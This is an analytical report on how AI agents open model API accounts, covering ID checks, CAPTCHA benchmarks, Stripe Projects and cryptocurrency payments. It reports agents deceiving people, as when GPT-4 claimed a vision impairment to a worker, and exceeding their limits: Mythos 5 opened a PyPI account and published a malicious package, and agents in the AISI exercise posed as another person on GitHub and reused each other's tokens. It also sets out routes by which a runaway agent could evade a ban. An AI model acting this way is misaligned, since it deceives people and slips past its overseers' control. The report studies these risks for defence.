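The DHS standard for liveness tolerated refusing up to 5% of genuine users, which would mean up to 50,000 refusals among a million customers. OpenAI does not give customers further details about a specific decision. In a forum post titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained that Persona had approved their documents on 8 August 2025 but OpenAI had still denied them access, with no meaningful recourse. One post cannot show how common this is, but OpenAI's rules allow it.

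In October 2026, *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, in the Russian outlet The Insider, described users whose accounts Anthropic had blocked after they verified with Russian passports. One said that he lived in New Zealand, which Anthropic supports, and had paid for another month two days earlier. Another appeared to be in Russia, which Anthropic does not support. *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, in UA.News, mentions other people who verified successfully with Russian driving licences, so a simple ban on Russian documents would not explain the blocks.

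Anthropic had not explained these cases. The June 2026 version of its *Identity verification on Claude* listed account creation from an unsupported location and use by under-18s among the reasons Anthropic bans people after verification. The August version gives only one example from a wider range of reasons, repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms.

Other customers object to the check itself. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes a user who compared it to *1984*. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer worried about what would happen to biometric data if a contractor went bankrupt or was hacked. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that the data can include facial geometry templates, or measurements of a face. A face is a strong anchor because a customer can't replace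 it, but that also makes a leak of face data more serious than a leak of a card number.

### What US law requires

No US federal law in force in early December 2026 appears to require model providers to identify everyone who buys API access. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed that April, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* describes the rule as not enacted. Even if enacted, it would have covered rented computing infrastructure and excluded American customers.

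The closest existing duty took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that companies need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will give large amounts of remote computing power to companies tied to China or certain other countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall into that group. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the same control as applying to data centres above a set computing capacity. The control depends on where companies are based and who owns them, and neither law firm describes a duty to check an ordinary API customer's ID.

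A US government order in June 2026 came closer to making identity checks necessary in practice. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality. The government had lifted the order by 1 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A provider that already knew its customers' nationalities would lose less business under a similar order, which gives providers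 a reason to check before the law requires it.

Congress has moved more slowly. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) reported in July that a House committee had unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, which targets people who extract a model's abilities through its outputs, had not become law.

Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts legal KYC requirements for limited purposes, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but argues that broader ones would threaten privacy, speech and innovation. Its main example is a law that makes AI companies monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky work from routine work, and that firms might avoid the field altogether. This objection is weaker against a single check at sign-up, which does not require the provider to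 judge what the customer is working on, though the privacy objection still applies.

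## How agents have fared at ordinary sign-up forms

Most sign-up forms ask for a working email address. Many also include a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software), and some require a code sent to a phone. AI agents have completed such forms without human help, including in two sets of tests in 2026 in which nobody had authorised them to open an account. None of the accounts in those tests was with a model provider.

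### How much of the 2023 GPT-4 test was staged

In 2023 many people heard that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Cox, in Vice, quoted a description by the non-profit Alignment Research Center that ended with the worker providing the answer. The centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals (now the independent organisation METR), later published most of the transcript, which is less impressive than the story, in *The TaskRabbit example*.

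The researchers gave the agent an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, along with a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. In its prompt, they told it that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire someone to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The agent had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it.

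The worker opened the 2Captcha account within minutes. When the login page showed another CAPTCHA, GPT-4 planned to pass it to a second copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the agent submitted the worker's last answer, and the test ended without a login. GPT-4 had persuaded a person to open an account for it, at a cost of $28.64 before the tip, but had not opened one itself.

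### CAPTCHA benchmarks

Passing a CAPTCHA reveals nothing about a customer that the provider could use to refuse them next time. CAPTCHAs can only keep software out, and they have become less effective at that since 2025.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% on average, and even the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, did much worse.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three leading models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. These results are hard to reconcile with the LessWrong reader's finding that almost every agent failed the same test, though that reader may have used weaker models.

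By February 2026, some CAPTCHAs no longer stopped AI agents. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved certain older types, such as picking out an animal, on the first attempt every time. It argues that agents succeed because many CAPTCHAs require only a few small choices, each of which an agent can check on the screen as it goes. The paper proposes harder types.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed results in *HLL*. They built ten types of puzzle on simulated web pages and tested eight models, which had to look at the page, click and drag without human help. The table gives the share of puzzles that the five strongest models solved.

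| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The last column covers eight of the ten puzzle types. In these tests, the page recorded the agent's clicks and drags and accepted a correct answer only if they were consistent with a genuine attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of puzzles from the same eight types when only the answer counted, so checking its actions as well cut its success rate by almost three quarters. For the best models, finding the answer is now easier than producing actions that pass the check.

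Even a 23.8% success rate may be enough for an agent that needs only one account. If a site allowed five attempts and they were independent, the agent would get through about 74% of the time. But the attempts would not really be independent, because success depended heavily on the type of puzzle. With the process checked, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60% of the puzzles that involved rearranging a board and none that involved restoring a scrambled picture. A site that showed it only the second type might have kept it out indefinitely.

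Commercial CAPTCHA services also check signals that Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce, so a real site could be harder than their simulation. But the models they tested are no longer current. Anthropic, for example, has since released Claude Opus 5.

### Agents that reported on their own sign-ups

A few owners let their agents operate freely on real websites, and some of these agents publish accounts of their attempts. These accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled test because they may omit help from the owner, but they cover whole sign-ups on working sites.

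Hermes, an agent that posts on the developer site DEV, kept a record of its attempts to sign up for websites. It registered at DEV with an email address and also registered at RapidAPI, a marketplace for access to online services. At Substack it completed eight of nine steps before a CAPTCHA stopped it. Reddit blocked it after detecting that its traffic came from a data centre, and Hacker News shadow-banned it, which usually means hiding a user's posts without telling the user. RapidAPI is the most similar of the five sites to a model provider. A model provider may also be less likely than Reddit to treat data-centre traffic as suspicious, since much of its customers' software runs in data centres.

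Another agent, Klaud, began running on OpenClaw on 2 February 2026. Its owner was paying $110 a month for its subscription and gave it the single task of earning enough to cover its own costs. In *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS*, posted under the name klaud-0x, the agent reports that it could not open a bank account, create accounts on freelance platforms, or sign up for Stripe, whose KYC check "requires a real face".

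Klaud instead built a paid data service on free hosting and priced it at $9 a month, payable in USDT, a cryptocurrency whose issuer keeps its price at about a dollar. It needed 13 subscribers to break even and had no revenue when it published the post.

klaud-0x describes no attempt to join any of the closed services, and gives a reason only for Stripe. Klaud may have tried and failed, or assumed that it would fail, or followed a rule against trying. Its list is therefore better evidence of what an agent believed about sign-up checks than of how well they work. Nor were those checks what kept it from earning. Klaud could already accept payment, and blamed its lack of income on the difficulty of reaching customers.

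### Accounts opened without permission in 2026

In at least two of the incidents that developers and testers disclosed in 2026, agents opened accounts without authorisation. According to Inc. Russia, the first happened in April during a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

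According to Anthropic's assessment of the incident, the model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed a PyPI account to do this, and an email address to open the account. It chose the plan within its first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, after spending most of the time in between on getting the account and uploading the package.

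Email providers asked for a phone number, which Mythos 5 did not have. It spent about 260 actions looking for one, during which it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but failed at both. Eventually it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and used it to register.

CAPTCHAs also delayed the agent. Inc. Russia counted about 150 pages on them in a 1,022-page transcript, and TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* describes the agent failing a five-letter puzzle and then others with pictures of crocodiles and frogs. Slowness was part of the trouble, as it had been for GPT-5, because the proof that the agent had solved a puzzle kept expiring before it finished the form. The agent eventually got through after many failed attempts, although Capelouto (2026), in *AI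 agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped it.

For opening a model API account, the failed search for a phone number matters more than the CAPTCHAs. Mythos 5 succeeded because it found an email service that didn't require one. At OpenAI, it would have needed a number to create its first API key, with no alternative. Phone codes are so cheap that the main obstacle was probably having no money at all. An agent with a few dollars, or with access to its owner's phone, would have had a much better chance.

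The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

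In the most serious case, an agent opened a GitHub account and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It then opened a second account, posing as another person, and used it to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code. GitHub's sign-up checks did not stop the agent from opening the accounts, even though it was using the Tor anonymity network. Its use of Tor eventually alerted AISI's security team. Anthropic confirmed that the agent was running its model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

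According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs while opening accounts with six companies that provide internet addresses or make a private machine reachable from outside. Unlike the PyPI sign-up, these sign-ups suggest that CAPTCHAs may hardly slow a capable model on some sites. However, the success rate is unknown because these figures don't include failed attempts.

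Agents also shared accounts. One Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login in a public place for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused another agent's GitHub tokens (secret strings that work much like API keys). If agents shared a model API account in the same way, one successful sign-up could give several agents access until the provider closed the account.

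Willison (2026), a software developer, was not surprised that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them open internet access and disabled the filters. AISI agrees that its set-up contributed, and says it had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would open an account uninvited. They matter less to whether it could, because the filters look for cyberattacks and filling in a sign-up form does not normally resemble one.

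Other well-known incidents of 2026 did not depend on an agent opening a new account. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* covers OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a personal assistant that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove a stranger from a waiting list. OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on at least ten outside websites, many of them wikis, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In October, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real web forms (not necessarily sign-up forms) during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

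### When an agent could sign up but declines

An agent may stop at a sign-up form because it can't complete the form or because its model declined to. These look the same from the outside but have different consequences for a provider. Inability tends to become less common as models improve. A refusal depends on the model's training and instructions, so it can disappear when the owner changes the prompt or the agent switches to another model.

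Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT solves CAPTCHAs if you tell it they’re fake* (2025) reports that developers have barred most public chat agents from solving CAPTCHAs, but that ChatGPT could still solve them. In PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*, one user said ChatGPT's agent ticked an "I am not a robot" box, while another said it refused a CAPTCHA. A third said Discord banned them after they asked an AI to create a server.

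In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The sender had read several sign-up forms but applied to none, because answering a question designed to screen out software would have required pretending to be a person. The email does not show whether an agent wrote it, or whether that agent could have passed the screening.

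Researchers who want to know what a model can do first have to get past its refusals. In METR's next study after the TaskRabbit test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), people stepped in only to get the agent past a refusal and did not help it when it was stuck.

The best evidence on how firm a refusal is comes from Anthropic, which restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript with small changes. Adding evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this, but not noticeably less likely to continue. Adding a line that said outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

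Reminders to stay within the task wore off quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. Telling an agent once, at the start of a long job, never to open accounts may therefore protect its owner less than the instruction suggests. Newer models do better but still exceed such limits. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

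In a follow-up, Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5, at the point where it was about to register, why it was going ahead if there was some chance that the site was real. It replied that registering a throwaway account was not the harmful step, and that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. A demand for a phone number evidently did not count as identity verification, since in the original run the model went on to spend those 260 actions trying to get one.

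## Stripe Projects, where an agent opens the account in a person's name

An agent whose owner is signed in to Stripe, the payments company, can get a model API account without filling in a sign-up form. In April 2026 OpenRouter joined Stripe Projects, a service that lets people and their agents open accounts with other companies from the command line. OpenRouter is a gateway that holds its own accounts with model companies and sells access to their models. According to *Create OpenRouter Accounts via CLI with Stripe Projects* (Watts, 2026), one command creates an OpenRouter account linked to the person's Stripe identity, issues an API key for more than 300 models, saves the key where the person's software can read it, and attaches their Stripe payment method.

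Watts, who writes for OpenRouter, overstates the change by describing opening accounts as the one thing a coding agent could not do before. Mythos 5 registered at PyPI in the same month without a service like Stripe Projects, though it needed hundreds of actions and used a throwaway email address that identified nobody. Stripe Projects makes opening an account far easier for the agent and links the account to a Stripe customer, whom the provider can refuse next time.

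### How Stripe vouches for the customer

Stripe designed the protocol with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In Cloudflare's (2026) example, an agent starts with no account, opens one, buys a web address and puts a working app online. The agent first reads a catalogue, a machine-readable list of services, and picks what the task requires. The owner doesn't need to have heard of the provider. Stripe asks each provider for its current plans and prices every ten minutes, according to a talk by Rami Banna, who leads the product, reported in *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026).

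Stripe then confirms to the provider which customer is signed in. If the provider has no account under that customer's email address, it immediately creates one and returns credentials for the agent. If it already has one, the customer must approve the connection on a login screen, so opening a new account takes less human involvement than connecting an existing one. This could help a provider that has banned someone if it kept the closed account on file, because a request with the same email address would match that account instead of creating a new one. Cloudflare does not describe this case.

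Stripe sends the provider a payment token instead of card details, and the agent never sees the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* defines the token as a reference to a stored payment method, with usage limits and an expiry date. Stripe grants each token to a single seller, so one stolen from OpenRouter would be useless at Cloudflare.

By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider. If model use cost $1 per million tokens, that would pay for 20 tasks of a hundred steps and 5 million tokens each. Stripe warns that three providers could together charge $300 a month. By November 2026 it listed more than 60 providers, so the theoretical maximum was above $6,000 a month.

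The limit protects better against accidents than against an agent that tries to spend more. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a developer's example of an agent that repeats a failed request all night and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. If only one provider were charging, the default limit would stop the bill at $100. But agents use the same Stripe commands as people, including the one that changes the limit, and Stripe's guide to Projects doesn't describe any separate approval by the owner.

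Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on Stripe's list, so anyone who wants an account directly with either company must still go through that company's checks. An OpenRouter customer can use other companies' models without signing up with those companies. Watts describes no step where OpenRouter asks whether a model company has banned the customer.

### What a person still has to do

According to InfoQ, a person still has to sign in to Stripe, set up a payment method and accept terms of service to open an account.

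Signing in is the hardest of these for an agent to get around. Stripe instructs agents to stop if a browser window opens for sign-in and wait until the user has finished. An agent could ignore the instruction, but it couldn't continue without the owner's login.

Stripe requires a payment method only for paid plans, and using one involves the same bank and card checks as other card payments. OpenRouter has a free tier that needs no card. Watts mentions access to all models only for the paid tier, so an agent on the free tier may be limited to weaker ones.

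Having to accept terms is hardly an obstacle for an agent. Cloudflare says a human must accept its terms, but Stripe's commands include a setting that accepts a provider's terms without asking anyone. Stripe's developer terms, published in March (Stripe, 2026), treat the decision to set up a service as acceptance.

Stripe also advises owners to sign in, connect their providers and add a card before they start the agent, so that no browser window interrupts it. A person may therefore have to act only once per Stripe account, and the agent can open later accounts alone. OpenAI, by comparison, asks for a phone code when each new account creates its first key.

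The reliability of Stripe's assurance depends on what Stripe knows about the customer. Its developer terms require accurate information and allow Stripe to verify identity, but do not oblige it to. For customers who arrive through another company's platform, Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* says that Stripe might ask for a legal name, a date of birth and a code sent by email, and that requirements vary by country. That is much less than the face check that Klaud, the agent trying to cover its own costs, gave as its reason for not joining Stripe, but Klaud wanted to receive money, while a Projects customer only spends it. If a free-tier account has no card attached, Stripe might know little more about the customer than a name and an email address.

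Cloudflare also lets any platform with signed-in users take Stripe's role. A provider that accepts several such platforms depends on the weakest of their sign-up checks.

General Compute, which sells model access through an API compatible with OpenAI's, asks for even less. The company's *Agent Signup* guide tells the agent to submit its user's email address, ask the user for the six-digit code sent there, and send the code back within 15 minutes. The company then issues an API key with $5 of free credit. The guide doesn't mention a card or a phone number.

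The person only has to read out the code, which an agent could do itself if it had access to the inbox or an email address of its own, like the one Mythos 5 found. General Compute's guide doesn't specify whether the company refuses disposable addresses. If it accepts them, a banned customer could return with a new address. If OpenRouter recognised a banned customer by their Stripe account, that customer would need a different Stripe account to return the same way.

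### A session its owner has forgotten

Suppose Alice, the owner of BobClaw, signs in to Stripe on a server at home, adds a card and asks BobClaw to build an app. A month later she has lost interest, but the server is still running and the session is still open, so BobClaw can go on opening accounts in her name.

Stripe intends agents to work over long periods. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna presents the Hermes agent's ability to return to a project over days or weeks as an advantage. Once an owner connects a provider account, the connection stays authorised until the owner explicitly removes it, even if the owner forgets about the agent. Stripe's terms make the owner solely responsible for ending the agent's authority.

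Before any ban, BobClaw could use the open session to set up a replacement account at any provider on the list with a command or two. It could also rent a server in the same session, since the list includes hosting companies such as Render and Fly.io. Eggsyntax counted hosting companies, model providers and financial firms as separate places to stop a runaway agent. With Stripe Projects, one login gives access to all three kinds of service, but Stripe can also stop paying for all of them at once.

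Alice might notice the charges. Stripe can show her what each provider has charged over the past six months, and her card statement would also show the payments. If BobClaw used only free services, there would be no charges for her to notice.

Even if she remembers, no single command undoes everything. The table combines Stripe's two guides.

| What Alice does | What it stops | What may continue |
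|---|---|---|
| Removes the service | The service at the provider | Keys already issued, until the provider cancels them |
| Disconnects the provider | Stripe's stored connection | Services at the provider, and possibly its access tokens |
| Replaces the API key | The old key, once the provider cancels it | A signed-in agent can fetch the new key |
| Lowers the spending limit | Charges above the new limit | Free services, and a signed-in agent can raise the limit again |

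Alice would do best to end BobClaw's Stripe session first and then cancel its keys at each provider. She could do much of this even without control of the server, because Stripe has providers set up services in accounts that the customer owns. Stripe also writes the keys to an ordinary text file on the owner's machine. A copied key would work elsewhere until someone cancelled it, although Watts writes that there is no risk of an agent leaking keys between environments because each key belongs to one project.

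Requiring approval for each purchase would largely solve the problem of the forgotten session, because an agent whose owner was absent would have to wait for an answer. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that in Claude Duet, Anthropic's app for small businesses, the owner must approve every purchase before Claude completes it. Stripe similarly advises companies that build Projects into their own products to get fresh approval before the agent connects a provider, adds a service or raises a spending limit, and to keep coding agents from calling Stripe's interface directly.

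That stricter version was still in private preview in November 2026, open only to companies Stripe had admitted. The command-line version had been in open beta since April and had grown from 49 providers in June to more than 60. Banna wrote in June that Stripe planned further security controls for autonomous agents.

### Whether one ban leads to another

A ban by Stripe has a wider effect than a ban by a provider. Stripe can end a customer's access to Projects at any time and for any reason, and anyone suspended from any Stripe service is barred from Projects. For example, a person who loses their Stripe account for card fraud is also barred from opening OpenRouter accounts through Projects. To enforce this, Stripe has to recognise the person if they sign up again with another email address.

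A Stripe ban does not automatically close the accounts the agent has already opened. Those accounts belong to the customer, and the providers run them. Stripe's (2026) agreement with providers forbids them to use revoked payment tokens, so Stripe can stop payments by revoking the tokens. But the agreement also lets providers bill for later purchases without Stripe, and a free account needs no token.

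The provisioning terms of that agreement do not require a provider to tell Stripe or other providers about a banned customer. Mestci describes a channel through which providers send account changes back to Stripe to keep its records up to date. OpenRouter may be able to report a ban this way, but Mestci does not mention bans. If OpenRouter banned BobClaw, Render could keep hosting it without knowing about the ban.

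OpenRouter itself would be well placed to recognise Alice if she or BobClaw came back through Stripe. Stripe may give a provider her name, email address and Stripe account identifier, and its terms also allow it to share her phone number, billing address and the last four digits of her card. The identifier is particularly useful against single-use card numbers, because it stays the same when the card on the Stripe account changes. The provider must still keep the identifier and check it, and Stripe's agreement forbids providers to keep such data for longer than necessary.

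PYMNTS's *Stripe’s $7 Billion OpenRouter Deal Turns AI Spend Into a New Treasury* (2026) covered Stripe's reported acquisition of OpenRouter in August. A combined company could close the gap between the two by comparing OpenRouter's bans with Stripe's customer records, but Cloudflare and the other providers would still have no duty to share theirs.

### Who the customer is when an agent acts

Under Stripe's terms, the person is the provider's customer and the agent is an "electronic agent", a category that already exists in American law on electronic transactions. The agent's purchases bind the person even if the person did not authorise them, the agent exceeded its authority, or a bug or hallucination caused them. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe.

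An agent made such a mistake in Cloudflare's own demonstration video. Someone asked it to use the address superseal.club, and it took superseal.cc instead, as a commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed. Under Stripe's terms, a customer in that position would owe the money.

These terms treat an agent's actions the same whether or not its owner permitted them, although the difference matters for judging what an agent can do alone. BobClaw has Alice's permission when it builds the app she asked for, but not when it opens an account she would have refused. The two look identical to Stripe and OpenRouter, and Alice is responsible for both. BobClaw has not used its own resources to open an account in either case. Being responsible gives owners a reason to watch their agents, but an owner who has forgotten the agent does not feel that pressure until a bill or a complaint arrives.

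Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about finance in *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that buy and sell. Identity rules for banks and payment firms assume a human account holder. When an agent controls a wallet or payment account, the "customer" might be the person who deployed it, the company that made the model or the developer of the agent's software. Mao and colleagues warn that criminals could exploit this uncertainty by passing money through chains of agents to hide who ultimately owns it.

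One proposal would make the deployer answerable for the agent. Whoever deploys an agent would first pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which would tie their legal identity to a cryptographic identifier for the agent. The company that runs the infrastructure would monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The agent would count as an automated process with no legal standing. This fits current law, since no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

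Mao and colleagues write that this arrangement avoids regulatory uncertainty, but their own reading of the rules is less certain. They rely on guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, but elsewhere they say only that the task force's definition "arguably" covers companies that run infrastructure for agents. Their proposal concerns cryptocurrency transfers, and they do not apply it to model API accounts.

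Stripe Projects already follows part of the plan, because it makes a person answerable for whatever the agent does. But the account identifier that Stripe sends belongs to the person rather than the agent, so a provider may not be able to tell apart two agents with the same owner. An identifier for each agent would let OpenRouter ban BobClaw and keep Alice as a customer, or warn other providers about BobClaw specifically.

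An agent identifier would work only where providers required it. A runaway agent could omit its identifier and sign up with a provider that asks only for an email code. A missing identifier would not look suspicious by itself, because ordinary software also sends requests to model APIs, and most of it would have no identifier.

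## Paying with cryptocurrency instead of an identity

Some sellers of model access don't ask for an email code or a card if the customer pays in cryptocurrency. In February 2026, the bitcoin wallet company Alby reported that an OpenClaw agent had rented a server, started a second agent on it, and paid one of these sellers in bitcoin for the second agent's model use, all without giving an email address or ID. A seller that wanted to ban such a customer would have no phone number, card or face scan to block if the customer came back.

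### An agent that bought model credit for another

Roland Bewick, a developer at Alby, announced the purchase on 11 February. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* names the two agents as Molty21, which belonged to Bewick, and AuTomek, which Molty21 started. Molty21 paid from an Alby wallet over the Lightning Network, a system built on bitcoin for almost instant small payments. It rented the server from LNVPS and bought the model credit from the gateway PayPerQ (PPQ). LNVPS requires no KYC check and PPQ requires no account, according to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Bewick.

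In the BobClaw example, Eggsyntax left open who would pay for the model that an agent's copy used. Molty21 paid for both AuTomek's server and its model use. AuTomek was a new agent with a job in Alby's marketing, not a copy of Molty21, but a copy would also have needed both.

The main account of these events comes from AuTomek, whose first assignment was to write about its own creation. AuTomek did not exist when Molty21 rented the server, so it must have worked from records or from what others told it. Alby also had a commercial reason to publish the story, because it offers tools that connect its wallet to OpenClaw. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* promotes these tools as part of a "financial nervous system" for autonomous software.

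PPQ confirmed the purchase and called it the first documented case of an AI agent buying credit from it autonomously. PPQ is a separate company with its own records, so the purchase very probably happened. It is less able to confirm that no person took part, because it asks customers for so little information that an agent's payment would look much like any other. It is still plausible that the agent acted alone, because renting a server and paying an invoice are easier than the sign-up that Mythos 5 completed at PyPI two months later.

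Neither Cryptoast nor the podcast notes identify who put the bitcoin in the wallet, but it was most likely Bewick or Alby. In Cryptoast's explanation, a person gives the agent a wallet and a model, and the agent obtains everything else. Alby describes a similar arrangement for its customers, in which the owner creates a wallet connection and gives the agent a secret that authorises payments from the wallet. A connection can have a monthly budget.

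A person also seems to have set the goal. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI* presents the episode as Bewick's project, and Alby called it an "experiment" when promoting an interview about it. Neither source quotes the instruction Molty21 received. If Bewick named the two sellers, the agent showed that it could follow a plan and pay. If he asked only for a second agent, it also showed that it could find sellers that would accept it as a customer.

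Later versions of the story left the person out entirely. *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted two weeks later, claims that no human knew what was happening and that nobody had given the agent permission to spend the money. But Bewick had announced the event himself, in a post that began "My @openclaw bot".

Molty21 did not use anyone's identity, which meets half the requirements for opening an account in the strict sense. The money was almost certainly a person's, and the agent spent it with permission. To survive a ban this way, an agent would need its own funded wallet and would have to buy new credit while it still had a working model.

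Bewick argues that owners should want this separation, because an agent that uses its owner's card ties everything it does to the owner's name. That might worry an owner, since Stripe's terms make the person liable even for purchases caused by a bug. But the link to a name also lets a provider refuse someone it has banned, and a wallet without a name removes that link.

### Payment by request

Molty21 bought credit in advance. Newer standards let an agent pay for each request as it makes it, without an account or an API key. The best known is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after code 402, "Payment Required", which has been part of the web's basic protocol since the 1990s but which, according to Alchemy's *What is x402?*, nobody had used.

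Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* sets out the exchange in four steps:

1. The agent sends an ordinary request.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment for that price and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the payment and returns the result with a receipt.

The payment is in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency with a steady price, like the USDT that Klaud asked for. With x402 it is usually USDC, which the company Circle issues and keeps at a dollar. The agent signs with its wallet's private key, a secret number that proves control of the coins. The signature normally fixes the amount, the recipient and an expiry time, so the seller cannot charge more or collect twice. A seller that doesn't want to handle the blockchain can have another company, called a facilitator, check and collect the payment. The seller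 learns which address paid, but not who controls it.

At $1 per million tokens, a hundred-step task like the one described earlier would cost about $5. Because the history grows with each step, the first request would cost a tenth of a cent and the last about 10 cents. Card processors often charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents per payment, so paying for each step separately by card would add about $30. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) gives such fees as a reason for agents to use bitcoin. Buying credit in advance also solves the problem, because it combines many small charges into one payment.

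Two other standards work in a similar way. The table draws on Cloudflare's page and on Jones (2026), in *AI Agents Pay With Bitcoin*.

| Standard | Developer | Money it carries | Who could freeze the payer's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase | Stablecoins such as USDC | The stablecoin's issuer |
| L402 | Lightning Labs | Bitcoin over the Lightning Network | Nobody, if the payer holds the keys |
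| Machine Payments Protocol | Tempo Labs and Stripe | Cards, stablecoins and bitcoin | Depends on the money used |

Model use does not fit this pattern perfectly, because the seller can't know the exact price until the model has finished its reply. All three standards therefore offer some way to pay once and make several requests. A December 2025 update to x402 added reusable sessions, according to Stellar, the organisation behind the blockchain of the same name. L402 lets later requests draw on a prepaid balance. This balance is a small account without a name on it, and the seller can close it because it has to recognise the customer who returns to use it.

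A customer banned by OpenAI loses any unspent credit, but a banned agent that pays by the request loses at most the price of one request. New wallets are free, instant and unlimited, so tying an account to a wallet address does not make the account expensive, slow or hard to replace.

It does better on linking, because the blockchains that carry USDC are public. An agent that moved its remaining coins to a new address would leave a permanent record connecting the old address to the new one. A seller that checked where its customers' coins came from could extend a ban to the new address. Individual Lightning payments do not appear on bitcoin's public ledger, so this check would work much less well for an agent like Molty21.

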